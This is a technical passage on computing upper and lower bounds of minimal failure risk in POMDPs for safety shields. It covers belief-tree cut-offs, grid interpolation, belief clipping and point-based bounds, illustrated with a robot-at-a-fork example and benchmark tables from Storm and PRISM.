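The shield then compares the values of the actions at the root with λ. In the fork with h = 2 and zero at the leaves, the first scan produces a lead of one. From there, another scan fails with probability 0.01 and taking the better branch fails with probability 0.1, so this belief has the value 0.01. "Scan" at the root therefore has the value 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

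With |A| actions and |O| observations, a tree of depth h can have (|A|·|O|)^h leaves. Four actions and five observations give 3.2 million leaves at depth 5 and about ten trillion at depth 10. Merging equal beliefs sometimes makes the tree much smaller. For example, ten scans at the fork can produce 1,024 sequences of readings but only 11 different beliefs.

A shield can also merge equal beliefs at different depths. The tree then becomes a graph with loops, which a single backward pass can't solve but standard methods for finite MDPs can. Suppose the shield expands only the five beliefs with a lead of at most two, and assumes a risk of 0 at a lead of three. Scanning at a lead of two then appears to carry a risk of 0.0129. That is still more than the 0.0122 for choosing a branch, so the result at the even belief is exactly 0.0361. Assuming a risk of 1 at a lead of three gives the same result.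 No tree of finite depth gives this exact value, because the robot can keep returning to the even belief after the tree ends. Bork and colleagues take the graph approach in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, unfolding the belief MDP itself, whereas earlier planners worked on the tree. Merging across depths helps only when beliefs recur exactly, which they rarely do in most systems.

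### Zero at the leaves

Assuming zero at every leaf gives the h-step minimal risk V_h(b), the lowest probability of failing within the next h actions. For any policy, a run that fails within h actions also fails within h + 1 actions, and therefore fails at some point. The same order holds for the lowest probabilities over all policies:

$$V_h(b) \le V_{h+1}(b) \le V(b)$$

So V_h(b) rises towards some limit W(b), which is at most V(b). To see that the limit is V(b) itself, note that there are finitely many actions and observations, so W satisfies the same equation as V:

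$$W(b) = \min_a \Big[ r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid b,a)\, W(b') \Big]$$

Let π be the policy that always takes an action with the smallest value in this equation. Applying the equation n times shows that W(b) equals π's probability of failing within n actions plus a nonnegative remainder. Since this holds for every n, W(b) is at least π's probability of ever failing. No policy has a risk below V(b), so W(b) ≥ V(b), and the two are equal.

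At the fork's even belief, V_h is 0.01, 0.0199, 0.0297, 0.0332 and 0.0349 for h = 1 to 5, and its limit is 0.0361. From h = 3 onwards, every two further actions shrink the gap to the limit by a factor of 5.7. A two-step shield with λ = 0.02 therefore allows a scan, although no policy has a total risk below 0.036. It would then allow another scan, whatever the readings were. A three-step shield with the same threshold would block the first scan.

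Other systems have no such warning sign. Suppose a robot enters a one-way corridor that ends in a pit after 50 moves. V_h is 0 for every h up to 49 and then jumps to 1, so a run of unchanged values doesn't show that the unfolding is deep enough. To determine when to stop, the shield also needs an upper bound that falls towards V. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) transforms the belief MDP and then gives a converging scheme of this kind for minimal risk in POMDPs.

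Some shields still assign the leaves a value of zero. Brorholt and colleagues use one for systems whose states are visible. It allows an action if some continuation keeps the next h steps safe with high enough probability. They acknowledge that it ignores the risk the run has already taken. If every run ends within h actions, truncation introduces no error because V_h and V are equal.

### Cut-off values that keep the guarantee

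The fix is to give every leaf a value no lower than its true minimal risk. Raising the value of a later belief cannot lower the value of any action that leads to it, and so cannot lower the minimum over actions either. By induction from the leaves, every value in the tree is at least the true one, whatever the depth.

The simplest safe choice is to assume a risk of 1 at every leaf, as if the run failed there. A concrete policy that uses only observations gives a better cut-off value. The shield computes the policy's alpha-vector, which lists its risk from each hidden state, only once. It can then evaluate any number of leaves with little computation per leaf.

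The table shows the resulting estimates for "scan" at the even belief. In the fourth column, the robot chooses the better branch as soon as it reaches a leaf. In the last column, it keeps scanning until the lead is three and then chooses a branch.

| Depth | Zero at the leaves (lower bound) | One at the leaves (upper bound) | Choose a branch at the leaf (upper bound) | Scan to a lead of three (upper bound) |
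|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.0381 |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.0381 |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.109 | 0.0489 | 0.0364 |
| 4 | 0.0332 | 0.0489 | 0.0489 | 0.0364 |
| 5 | 0.0349 | 0.0489 | 0.0383 | 0.0361 |

With λ = 0.05, a shield that assumes failure at the leaves has to unfold the tree four actions deep before it can allow the scan. With the scanning policy as its cut-off, one action is enough. However, the policy has to continue its count from the tree. If it restarted from zero at each leaf, the estimate at depth 1 would rise from 0.0381 to 0.0477, because the robot would discard the reading it had just taken. A policy with memory has a separate alpha-vector for each memory state, and the shield can use whichever gives the lowest risk at the leaf.

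Zero remains a valid cut-off value where the shield can prove permanent safety, for example with the support-based methods for zero-risk shields.

Proofs of this kind matter most when runs may never end. If the robot at the fork could also wait at no risk, its minimal risk would be 0, since it could wait forever. But if the leaves count as failures, a robot still waiting at the last level counts as having failed, so the estimate is at least 0.0361 at every depth. Using "wait forever" as the cut-off policy gives the correct value of 0 immediately.

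Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, describe the same problem in approximating the highest probability of reaching a target. They identify two causes. The agent may be able to stay forever among a few belief supports, as the waiting robot does, or an observation that would resolve a branch may remain possible at every step but become ever less likely. In both cases, the total weight of the unresolved leaves doesn't shrink to zero as the tree deepens.

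If good policies do end the run, a designer can calculate a sufficient depth. Suppose the best policy ends the run with probability at least q in every block of n actions, wherever it starts. Then after

$$T = n \left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log (1-q)} \right\rceil$$

actions, the probability that the run is still going is at most ε, so assuming failure at the leaves overstates the minimal risk by at most ε. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) uses this formula for systems in which the agent is certain to learn the true state eventually, and notes that the depth can be exponential in the size of the model. At the fork, the best policy ends the run within three actions with probability at least 0.825. For ε = 0.001 the formula gives a depth of 12, though 8 is already enough.

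### Cut-offs in Storm

Bork and colleagues built cut-offs into Storm, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards in MDPs and related models. Their version maximizes an expected reward. When the unfolding stops at a belief, they replace all of that belief's actions with a single transition to an artificial goal state, with a reward no higher than the belief's true value. Storm can solve the resulting finite MDP by standard methods, and the MDP's value is a lower bound on the maximum expected reward.

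For minimal risk, a cut-off belief leads to a bad state with probability u and to a safe final state with probability 1 − u, where u is an upper bound on the risk. Storm then minimizes the probability of reaching a bad state. When maximizing non-negative rewards, zero is always a valid cut-off value. For risk, the value that is always valid is 1, so a designer who copies the zero from the reward version gets an unsafe shield.

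In their experiments, the cut-off policy has no memory, and a heuristic derives it from the solution of the fully visible system. The unfolding stops when the number of beliefs exceeds the number of states times the size of the largest group of states that look alike. The table gives some of their 2022 results with cut-offs alone, next to a bound from the opposite side that they computed with a different method.

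| Model | States | Beliefs | Time | Quantity | Cut-off bound | Opposite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel 06 | 208 | 4,576 | under 1 s | highest success probability | at least 0.67 | at most 0.69 |
| Refuel 08 | 470 | about 20,000 | under 1 s | highest success probability | at least 0.45 | at most 0.51 |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | about 30,000 | under 1 s | highest success probability | at least 0.79 | at most 0.94 |
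| Netw-p 3-8-20 | about 200,000 | about 1 million | 290 s | highest expected reward | at least 769 | at most 819 |
| Rocks 12 | 6,553 | about 30,000 | 1.4 s | lowest expected cost | at most 38 | at least 20 |

The speed is impressive, since the rival tool PRISM took 4,625 seconds to reach the same lower bound on Refuel 06. Most bounds were reportedly less than 10 percent off, but a shield has to minimize, and in four of the seven minimization problems the cut-off bound was 1.7 to 2.1 times the opposite bound. For the smaller of the two network models among these four, PRISM had an upper bound of 3.2 where the cut-offs gave 6.56, so the cut-offs caused most of the gap. Belief clipping, which shifts a little probability to reach a nearby belief, closed most of the gap on the Rocks models but not on the network ones.

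An error that is small relative to a success probability can also be large relative to the corresponding risk. If every drone run that misses its goal counts as a failure, the bounds of 0.79 and 0.94 put the minimal risk between 0.06 and 0.21. These bounds are too loose to determine whether a shield with λ = 0.1 should let the drone start.

### Better cut-off policies

Later work has mostly looked for better policies to use at the leaves. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines Storm with PAYNT, a tool that searches for finite-state controllers. These are policies with a fixed number of memory states that choose each action based on the current memory state and observation. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers as cut-off policies, and PAYNT narrows its search using the controllers that Storm extracts from the unfolding.

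PAYNT and Storm have difficulty with different problems. In one small example, the best policy is to repeat a single action, which takes four steps on average. PAYNT finds it in under a second, while Storm has infinitely many beliefs to explore and gets about 4.1 steps after unfolding 1,000 of them. Another example has only nine beliefs, so Storm handles it easily, but PAYNT has to consider about 20 billion candidate controllers.

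A larger model combined such problems, with the aim of minimizing the expected number of steps. Storm alone reached 18,870 steps in 15 minutes, and PAYNT alone reached 8,223. Using PAYNT's controller at the leaves improved Storm's result to 6,471, and passing controllers back and forth between the tools led to the optimum of 4,805. This model was designed to demonstrate the benefit of the combination. Across their benchmarks, Andriushchenko and colleagues report values up to 40 percent better and a quarter of the memory use of belief exploration alone. For a shield, it is probably better to use computing time on improving the cut-off policy before increasing the depth. The remaining gap between the bounds still needs to be checked, since Fijalkow and colleagues note in 2026 that the bounds from PRISM and Storm are sound but have no general guarantee of converging.

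### In advance or at run time

A designer can unfold the beliefs before the system starts and store the allowed actions, or let the shield unfold a new tree before each decision.

Computing in advance makes decisions fast and allows hours of computation. But the stored part of the tree has to cover every belief the agent might reach, including those that follow from odd but permitted actions, because outside it the shield has only the cut-off policy. Heck and colleagues describe a related problem with visible states, where a shield that restricts the agent as little as possible may have to store a large set of histories and actions. They also build shields incrementally at run time, which they found to be safe and significantly more permissive than the alternatives.

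At run time, the shield only has to consider futures of the current belief, but it has to finish before the next decision. Reusing the relevant part of the previous tree saves little computation, because almost all of a tree's beliefs are at its last level, which has to be computed anew. With four actions and five observations, a tree of depth 4 has about 168,000 beliefs, of which the shield can reuse about 8,400.

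The designer can sensibly combine the two by computing a good cut-off policy in advance and letting the shield unfold as many levels as time allows. The shield should also keep the policy on which it based its last certificate, which takes the safest actions in the tree and then follows the cut-off policy. If the next computation runs out of time, the shield can impose that policy's next action, and the risk it certified earlier still holds.

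### Reaching a goal safely within a fixed number of steps

For some tasks, the finite horizon is part of the requirement. Wang's *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability and Quantitative Objectives* considers robots that must finish a task in at most h steps because time or energy is limited. The robot must reach a belief in which the probability of having achieved the goal is above one threshold. At every belief before that, the probability of being in an unsafe state must be below a second threshold. Both conditions must hold for every possible sequence of observations, not just on average.

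Wang illustrates the difference with a robot that picks up a cup. Either hand hits the shelf with probability 0.1, and the limit on the unsafe probability is 0.2. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with probability 0.85. But if the sensor reports no cup after a left-handed attempt, the probability that the robot has hit the shelf rises to 0.28. With the right hand, it stays at 0.1 whatever the sensor reports. A limit on the average risk allows both hands, while Wang's requirement allows only the right hand.

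His offline method avoids building the whole tree. It describes all acceptable paths of a given length as logical constraints, and a solver searches for one path, with a specific observation at each step. The method then checks the other possible observations along the path, starting from the last step, and tries to find a valid continuation for each. If an observation has none, the method rules out the path's beginning and runs the solver again to find another path. If no paths remain, it increases the length.

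In a simulated kitchen with up to four obstacles and a limit of 20 steps, the method examined about 120 of more than 10²¹ paths in the largest test. Running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, since a complete policy needs an action for every observation.

The guarantee applies to each belief separately. If unsafe states are permanent and the robot can't tell that it has entered one, the belief accumulates past risk, so the limit also covers the run so far. In the kitchen, a state is unsafe when the robot and an obstacle are in the same place, but the robot can then move on. If it faced a fresh 4 percent chance of collision at each of 20 steps, every belief could satisfy a limit of 5 percent while the probability of at least one collision was 56 percent.

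In other cases, the requirement is stricter than a limit on Q. At the fork, with a limit of 0.05 on the unsafe probability, no policy meets the requirement for any h. If the robot notices failures, a failed scan leads to a belief that is certainly unsafe. If it doesn't, the readings may alternate between left and right until the steps run out, and the robot must then choose a branch with a risk of at least 0.1. The total risk of 0.0361 is below the limit only because such sequences are rare.

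Wang's online method plans for a sample of the observations and replans if a different one occurs. The user sets a limit on the probability of replanning, and Wang proves that the probability of ending up without a valid plan doesn't exceed that limit. Before acting on a plan, the method also checks that each observation it left out would lead to a belief within the safety limit. A robot that can't find a new plan is therefore within the safety limit at that moment, but it has no certified next action, so a shield that used this method would need a fallback policy.

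## Discretizing the belief space

Beliefs rarely repeat exactly, so unfolding them seldom produces a finite model. A designer can force them to repeat by choosing a finite set of beliefs, called a grid, and replacing every other belief with nearby grid beliefs. The result is a finite MDP, which standard tools can solve without a limit on the number of actions. However, each replacement introduces an error, and the usual replacement method underestimates the minimal risk, which is unsafe.

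### Building the grid

Lovejoy described the standard way to construct a grid of beliefs in 1991, in *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. With resolution M, the grid contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/M. For two states and M = 2, these are the belief that assigns probability 1/2 to each state and the two beliefs that assign probability 1 to one state.

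Suppose an action leads to a belief b′ that isn't on the grid. The construction writes b′ as a weighted average of nearby grid beliefs g₁, g₂ and so on:

$$b' = \sum_i w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

When the belief MDP would move to b′, the grid MDP moves to each neighbour gᵢ with probability wᵢ. At the fork, a first reading of "left" gives a belief of 0.9 that the hazard is on the left. On the grid with M = 2, the grid MDP moves with probability 0.8 to the belief that the hazard is certainly on the left, and with probability 0.2 to the even belief, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

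With more states, there are many possible choices of neighbours. Triangulation settles the choice by dividing the belief space into small triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with grid beliefs at the corners. The neighbours of a belief are the corners of the triangle that contains it, so a belief over n states has at most n. Lovejoy used a triangulation due to Freudenthal, for which a program can calculate the corners directly. Take M = 4 and the belief (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) over three states:

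1. For each state, add its probability to those of all later states and multiply by M. This gives 4, 1.8 and 0.6.
2. Round each number down, which gives (4, 1, 0), and keep the remainders 0, 0.8 and 0.6.
3. Add 1 to the entry with the largest remainder, then to the entry with the next largest, and stop when the remainder is 0. This gives two more lists, (4, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 1).
4. Turn each list into a belief by subtracting from every entry the one after it and dividing by M. The neighbours are (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).
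5. The weights are the gaps between the sorted remainders: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

The weighted average of the three neighbours is the original belief. *Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Hauskrecht, 2000) treats this weighted averaging as one case of a general scheme that combines a set of grid points with any rule for estimating the values between them. The direction of the error is known for the weighted average, but other rules, such as rounding each belief to the nearest grid point, can overstate or understate the risk.

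The main drawback is the size of the grid. A grid over n states has

$$\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}$$

points. If the agent can observe part of the state, the designer needs a separate grid only for each group of states that look alike, so n is the size of such a group:

| States that look alike | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 91 |
| 5 | 15 | 70 | 1,820 |
| 9 | 45 | 495 | 125,970 |
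| 20 | 210 | 8,855 | about 141 million |

A uniform grid is therefore practical if only a few possibilities are hidden at any time, however large the rest of the system is.

### Why interpolation understates the risk

Since minimal risk is concave, averaging it over the neighbours gives at most its true value at the belief between them:

$$V(b') \ge \sum_i w_i\, V(g_i)$$

The error has the same direction in the whole grid MDP. Let Ṽₖ(g) be the lowest probability of failing within k actions in the grid MDP, starting from the grid belief g. For k = 0 this is 0 wherever the run hasn't already failed, so it is no larger than V(g). Now suppose that Ṽₖ is no larger than V at every grid belief. Then for every action a,

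$$r(g,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid g,a) \sum_i w_i\, \tilde V_k(g_i) \;\le\; r(g,a) + \sum_o P(o, \text{no failure} \mid g,a)\, V(b') = Q(g,a)$$

where b′ is the belief after observation o and the gᵢ are its neighbours. Taking the minimum over actions gives Ṽₖ₊₁(g) ≤ V(g). The inequality therefore holds for every k, and also for the limit Ṽ, the value that a model checker computes for the grid MDP.

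At the fork with M = 2, the risk is 0 at the two certain beliefs, because the robot takes the other branch. Let x̃ be the grid value at the even belief. A scan fails with probability 0.01. Otherwise the robot returns to the even belief with probability 0.2 and reaches certainty with probability 0.8:

$$\tilde x = 0.01 + 0.99\,(0.2\,\tilde x + 0.8 \times 0)$$

This gives x̃ = 0.0125, about a third of the true minimal risk of 0.0361. With λ = 0.02, a shield using the grid estimate would allow the scan, whereas an exact shield would block it.

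In the grid MDP, the robot in effect learns after each reading which of the neighbouring grid beliefs to hold. A single noisy reading therefore reveals where the hazard is in eight cases out of ten. If the grid contained only the certain beliefs, the robot would learn the state after every action, and interpolation would give the bound from full observability, 0.01 for "scan". Hauskrecht's fast informed bound is at least as tight, since it lets the agent learn each state one step late. It doesn't improve the result at the fork, because the hazard never moves and information about its position is just as useful one step late.

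Even exact risks at the grid points wouldn't make the interpolation safe. With the exact risks of 0.0361 at the even belief and 0 at certainty, the interpolated risk at a belief of 0.9 is 0.2 × 0.0361 = 0.0072, but the true risk is 0.0263. Upper bounds have the same problem, so a designer can't get a safe shield by computing them at the grid points and interpolating between them.

The grid value is still useful as a lower bound for blocking actions. In a related problem, where the agent minimizes its average cost per step over an infinite run, Yu and Bertsekas (2004) likewise found that their discretized approximation is a lower bound on the best achievable cost.

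A finer grid usually gives a better bound, but not always. At the fork, M = 10 gives 0.0261 at the even belief, while interpolation with M = 11 gives 0.0256. M = 11 does worse because the robot often visits the beliefs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which are multiples of 1/10 but not of 1/11. Doubling the resolution avoids this problem because it keeps all the old points.

It is also hard to know in advance how fine the grid must be. Bonet's method in *An ε-Optimal Grid-Based Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* achieves any chosen accuracy, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of states. It also relies on a discount factor, which limits how much errors in the distant future can add up. The undiscounted probability of ever failing has no such advance guarantee, so the designer has to compute a bound from the other side and check the gap between the two bounds.

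### Testing the policy that the grid suggests

Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, get the opposite bound by extracting a policy from the grid. They step through the true beliefs and, at each one, choose an action that is best according to the grid values. This gives a finite-memory policy, whose performance they compute exactly in the original POMDP. The policy's risk is an upper bound on the minimal risk, because no policy can have a lower risk than the minimum.

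At the fork, the method works much better than the grid value suggests. With M = 2, the extracted policy scans at leads of zero, one and two, and chooses a branch at a lead of three. Its only mistake is at a lead of two, where it scans again because the grid puts the risk of doing so at 0.0103, below the 0.0122 risk of choosing a branch. The policy's true risk is 0.0381. The three-point grid therefore places the minimal risk between 0.0125 and 0.0381, so a shield with λ = 0.05 can allow the scan.

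Norman and colleagues implemented the method in the model checker PRISM. The longer journal version, Norman (2017), describes a maze with 14 states in which a robot minimizes the expected number of steps to a target:

| Resolution | Grid points | Lower bound from the grid | Upper bound from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
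| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

The policy from the coarsest grid sometimes never reached the target, so its expected number of steps was infinite. From resolution 3 onwards, the extracted policy was optimal, but confirming this took a grid with nearly seven times as many points. The journal version also notes that raising the resolution by one can make the bounds worse, although they eventually converge.

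Two of the 2015 case studies show how strongly the amount of computation depends on the number of hidden values. One is a network device that should prevent a hidden bit from leaking through message timing. The other is a protocol in which the sender picks a secret number between 1 and K, and the receiver tries to obtain the message while still being able to deny it. The goal in both is to find the highest probability that an adversary succeeds, so here the grid gives the upper bound and the policy gives the lower bound.

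| Model | Hidden values | Resolution | Grid points | Time | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network device | 3 | 2 | 342 | 0.7 s | 0.940 to 0.992 |
| Network device | 3 | 40 | 4,845 | 4.0 s | 0.940 to 0.941 |
| Protocol, K = 4 | 5 | 24 | 79,278 | 5.9 s | 0.25 to 0.25 |
| Protocol, K = 8 | 9 | 4 | 23,435 | 4.8 s | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| Protocol, K = 8 | 9 | 8 | 318,312 | 305 s | 0.125 to 0.237 |

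The protocol's true value is 1/K, and the extracted policy achieved it in every run. With nine hidden values, the grid's bound was still nearly twice the true value, even with 318,312 points.

This pattern suits a shield, which can allow actions using only the upper bound from the extracted policy. A designer who mainly wants to certify actions can therefore use a coarse grid to find good policies. The lower bound matters when deciding whether more computation could unblock an action.

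### Belief clipping

In 2022, Bork and colleagues introduced belief clipping, which gets a safe bound directly from one grid point instead of splitting the belief among several neighbours. It removes some probability from the belief so that what remains, rescaled to add up to 1, is exactly a grid belief b′. It then assumes the worst about the part it removed.

Let δ(s) be the probability removed from state s, and Δ the total removed. Then

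$$b(s) = (1-\Delta)\,b'(s) + \delta(s)$$

Bork and colleagues prove their inequality for the highest expected reward, with the removed part earning the lowest reward possible from each state. The following version for minimal risk is a derivation from their argument. Let maxrisk(s) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from s under any policy, including policies that can see the state. It is a standard calculation on the finite set of states. For any policy π that uses only observations, with alpha-vector α,

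$$R_\pi(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s) = (1-\Delta)\,R_\pi(b') + \sum_s \delta(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

No policy has a risk above maxrisk(s) from state s, and V(b) is at most the risk of any policy at b. Therefore

$$V(b) \le (1-\Delta)\,R_\pi(b') + \sum_s \delta(s)\,\text{maxrisk}(s)$$

This holds for every π, so it holds for the lowest possible R_π(b′), which is V(b′):

$$V(b) \le (1-\Delta)\,V(b') + \sum_s \delta(s)\,\text{maxrisk}(s)$$

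The same inequality follows if entering a bad state gives a reward of −1 in the original version. It still holds when an upper bound replaces V(b′).

At the fork, maxrisk is 1 for both positions of the hazard, since a robot can always drive into it. After a first reading of "left", the belief is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Removing the 0.1 leaves certainty that the hazard is on the left, where the minimal risk is 0, so the bound is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Moving to the even belief instead would require removing 0.8 from "left" and give a bound above 0.8. Using the bound of 0.1, "scan" at the even belief has a risk of at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109.

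That bound is safe but too high for λ = 0.05. Adding the beliefs 0.1 and 0.9 to the grid makes it much lower, because the belief after a single reading no longer needs clipping. The next belief off the grid comes at a lead of two, where clipping to certainty adds 0.0122 to the risk bound at that belief. Choosing a branch there has the same risk and is the best action, so the upper bound at the even belief is the exact value, 0.0361. The lower bound from interpolation rises to 0.0261.

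| Grid beliefs in "hazard left" | Interpolation (lower bound) | Policy from the grid (upper bound) | Clipping (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0381 | 0.109 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0.0261 | 0.0381 | 0.0361 |
| 0, 0.0122, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9878, 1 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 | 0.0361 |

With the five-point grid, a shield can allow the scan at λ = 0.05 and block it with certainty at λ = 0.02. At λ = 0.03, the five-point grid's bounds don't determine whether to allow the scan, but the seven-point grid's bounds do. A uniform grid with M = 10 has eleven points but gives the same bounds as the five-point grid, since the robot never uses the other six.

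To achieve the bound, the robot has to follow a fallback policy designed for the clipped belief b′, even though its true belief is b. If the robot receives an observation that is impossible under b′, the true state belongs to the part that clipping removed, and the bound already allows for the worst possible behaviour from there.

The risk assigned to the removed part can be much too high. A drone that can always dive into the ground has a maxrisk of 1 almost everywhere, even though no sensible policy would make it dive. The designer can lower the assigned risk by forbidding such actions in the whole calculation, including the values at the grid points. The proof still works for the policies that remain, and the result is still an upper bound on V.

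### When clipping is worth the time

For a given grid belief b′, the smallest possible Δ has a simple formula. The part that remains can't exceed the original probability of any state, so

$$\Delta = 1 - \min_{s:\,b'(s)>0} \frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}$$

Choosing among many candidates takes the most computation. Bork and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if the program selects it and 0 otherwise, and the program minimizes Δ. Storm solves one such program for every belief it clips. The smallest Δ doesn't always give the lowest risk bound, because Δ doesn't account for the risk at b′ or the differences in maxrisk between states. With only a few candidates, a shield could calculate the full bound for each and take the lowest.

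The experiments compared cut-offs alone with cut-offs plus clipping, at grid resolutions of 2, 3, 4 and 6 and with a two-hour limit. Clipping helped most on the Rocks models, in which a robot must use a noisy and costly sensor to find out which rocks to collect. On Rocks 12, cut-offs alone gave an upper bound of 38 on the expected cost. Adding clipping at resolutions 2 and 3 did not change this bound, but resolution 4 reduced it to 20, equal to the lower bound, and resolution 6 gave 21. The runs with clipping took between about a minute and an hour and a half, while cut-offs alone took 1.4 seconds.

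On most other models, the extra time did not improve the bound. For Refuel 06, a navigation task with limited fuel, the bound remained at 0.67 while the time rose from under a second to 24 seconds and then 92 seconds as the resolution increased. For the large network model Netw-p 3-8-20, resolution 2 took 6,640 seconds instead of 290 and gave the same bound, and the finer grids timed out. The bounds for Drone 4-1 and Refuel 08 also did not improve at resolution 2, and both models timed out at every higher resolution. Bork and colleagues conclude that clipping generally doesn't improve on cut-offs.

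A shield might do somewhat better than these results suggest, because risk can't exceed 1 and so every candidate gives a finite bound. In problems that minimize a cost, the worst-case cost from a state can be infinite, which makes many candidates useless. Clipping seems most promising where beliefs approach a limit slowly without ever repeating.

### Refining only where it matters

A uniform grid spends most of its points on beliefs that the agent never reaches. In 2020, Bork and colleagues built a method into Storm that constructs the grid MDP during the search and refines it in rounds. They describe it for the highest risk. For minimal risk the bounds swap places, and the loop computes a lower bound as follows:

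1. Start with a grid of resolution 3 for each observation.
2. Explore outwards from the starting belief, and calculate neighbours only for beliefs that the search reaches.
3. Stop at a belief if its lower and upper bounds are already close, or if it seems unlikely to matter. Use a cut-off value there.
4. Solve the finite MDP.
5. Double the resolution for observations whose beliefs lie far from their neighbours, connect earlier beliefs to the new grid points where this would help, and repeat.

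The largest gap that counts as close starts at 0.1 and shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round. A belief matters if a nearly optimal policy from the previous round can reach it. After the first round, there is also a limit on how many beliefs the search may explore.

To decide where to refine, the loop gives each belief a score. If the belief has n possible states and its largest neighbour weight is w, the score is

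$$\frac{n\,w - 1}{n - 1}$$

A belief on the grid scores 1, and one with equal weights on n neighbours scores 0. At the fork with three grid points, a belief of 0.9 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it scores 0.6. An observation's score is the lowest among its beliefs, scaled down if its resolution is lower than that of other observations. The loop refines observations that score below a threshold, which starts at 0.1 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1 in each round. It therefore eventually refines every observation with an interpolation error.

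An alternative version also varies the resolution from belief to belief. Among the resolutions within the limit, it uses the one that gives the fewest neighbours, or the largest of these if several tie. With a limit of 11 at the fork, it would use resolution 10 for the beliefs 0.5 and 0.9, because both are grid points at that resolution. This would avoid the loss of accuracy from M = 11.

### The 2020 comparison with PRISM

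Bork and colleagues compared Storm with the PRISM method, with a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory per run. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what building the grid during the search can save. At resolution 12, PRISM ran out of memory on nine of the ten main models with infinitely many reachable beliefs, while Storm finished eight. The table gives results for problems that minimize a quantity, as a shield does. The last column gives the best result Storm's refinement loop reached within half an hour.

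| Model | PRISM, resolution 4 | Storm, resolution 4 | Storm, refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 4-0.1 (cost) | 4.06 to 4.7 in 2 s | at least 4.06 in under 1 s | at least 4.61 |
| Netw 2-8-20 (cost) | 3.03 to 3.2 in 42 s | at least 2.97 in under 1 s | at least 3.2 |
| Netw 3-8-20 (cost) | 5.54 to 6.77 in 1,777 s | at least 5.11 in 4.8 s | at least 6.72 |
| Rocks 12 (cost) | timed out | at least 19.9 in 1.3 s | exactly 20 |
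| Crypt 4 (probability) | 0 to 0.33 in 18 s | at least 0 in 2.8 s | exactly 0.33 |
| Crypt 6 (probability) | out of memory | at least 0 in 18 s | at least 0 |

Storm was faster than PRISM by up to several orders of magnitude. Bork and colleagues attribute this mostly to building the model during the search, and partly to better engineering. The comparison isn't entirely even, because PRISM also extracts and tests a policy to get the second bound, and its lower bounds on the network models were somewhat tighter. Storm spent most of its time storing beliefs and calculating neighbours rather than solving the resulting MDP.

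The two Crypt models are the closest to a shield's problem, since they minimize a probability. On Crypt 6, the true minimum is 0.2, but at resolution 12 Storm explored about two million beliefs and still gave a lower bound of 0. If the target were a bad state, a shield that used this bound as the risk would treat the risk as zero, even though the safest policy would fail with probability 0.2. The refinement loop with the standard triangulation also remained at 0 after about ten million beliefs, but with the variable resolution it found the exact value using 6,360 beliefs.

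The grid was unnecessary for Crypt 6, which has only about 20,000 reachable beliefs. Storm solved the complete belief MDP in 6.6 seconds. The grid was even less necessary for the secret-number protocol with K = 8. In the version that Bork and colleagues tested, PRISM used about 200,000 grid points at resolution 12 and placed the answer between 0.13 and 0.22. Only 52 beliefs were reachable, and Storm computed the exact value from them in under a second. A designer should therefore check whether the reachable beliefs are few enough to list before building a grid.

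## Computing bounds at selected beliefs

Unlike methods that use a uniform grid, point-based methods compute bounds only at beliefs the system can reach, and they store a policy at each one instead of a number. A policy has a definite risk at every belief, so a policy computed at one belief also gives a safe bound on risk at all the others.

### A set of policies as an upper bound

Let Γ be a finite set of alpha-vectors, each listing the risks of one observation-based policy from every hidden state. The upper bound at belief b is the lowest of their weighted sums:

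$$U(b) = \min_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$$

Each sum is the risk of a real policy, and no policy has a risk below V(b), so U(b) ≥ V(b). This holds at every belief, including those not used to find the policies.

At the fork, the policy "scan until one side leads by two, then go" has a risk of 0.0361 from an even start, wherever the hazard is. After a first "left", the policy has a different alpha-vector because its risk depends on the hazard's location. If the hazard is on the left, the next scan fails with probability 0.01, sends the robot to the safe branch with probability 0.891 and returns it to an even count with probability 0.099. The risk is 0.01 + 0.099 × 0.0361 = 0.0136. If the hazard is on the right, another "left" sends the robot into it, and the risk is 0.01 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.891 × 0.0361 = 0.1411. The exact minimal risk at the belief (0.9, 0.1) is the weighted sum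 0.9 × 0.0136 + 0.1 × 0.1411 = 0.0263.

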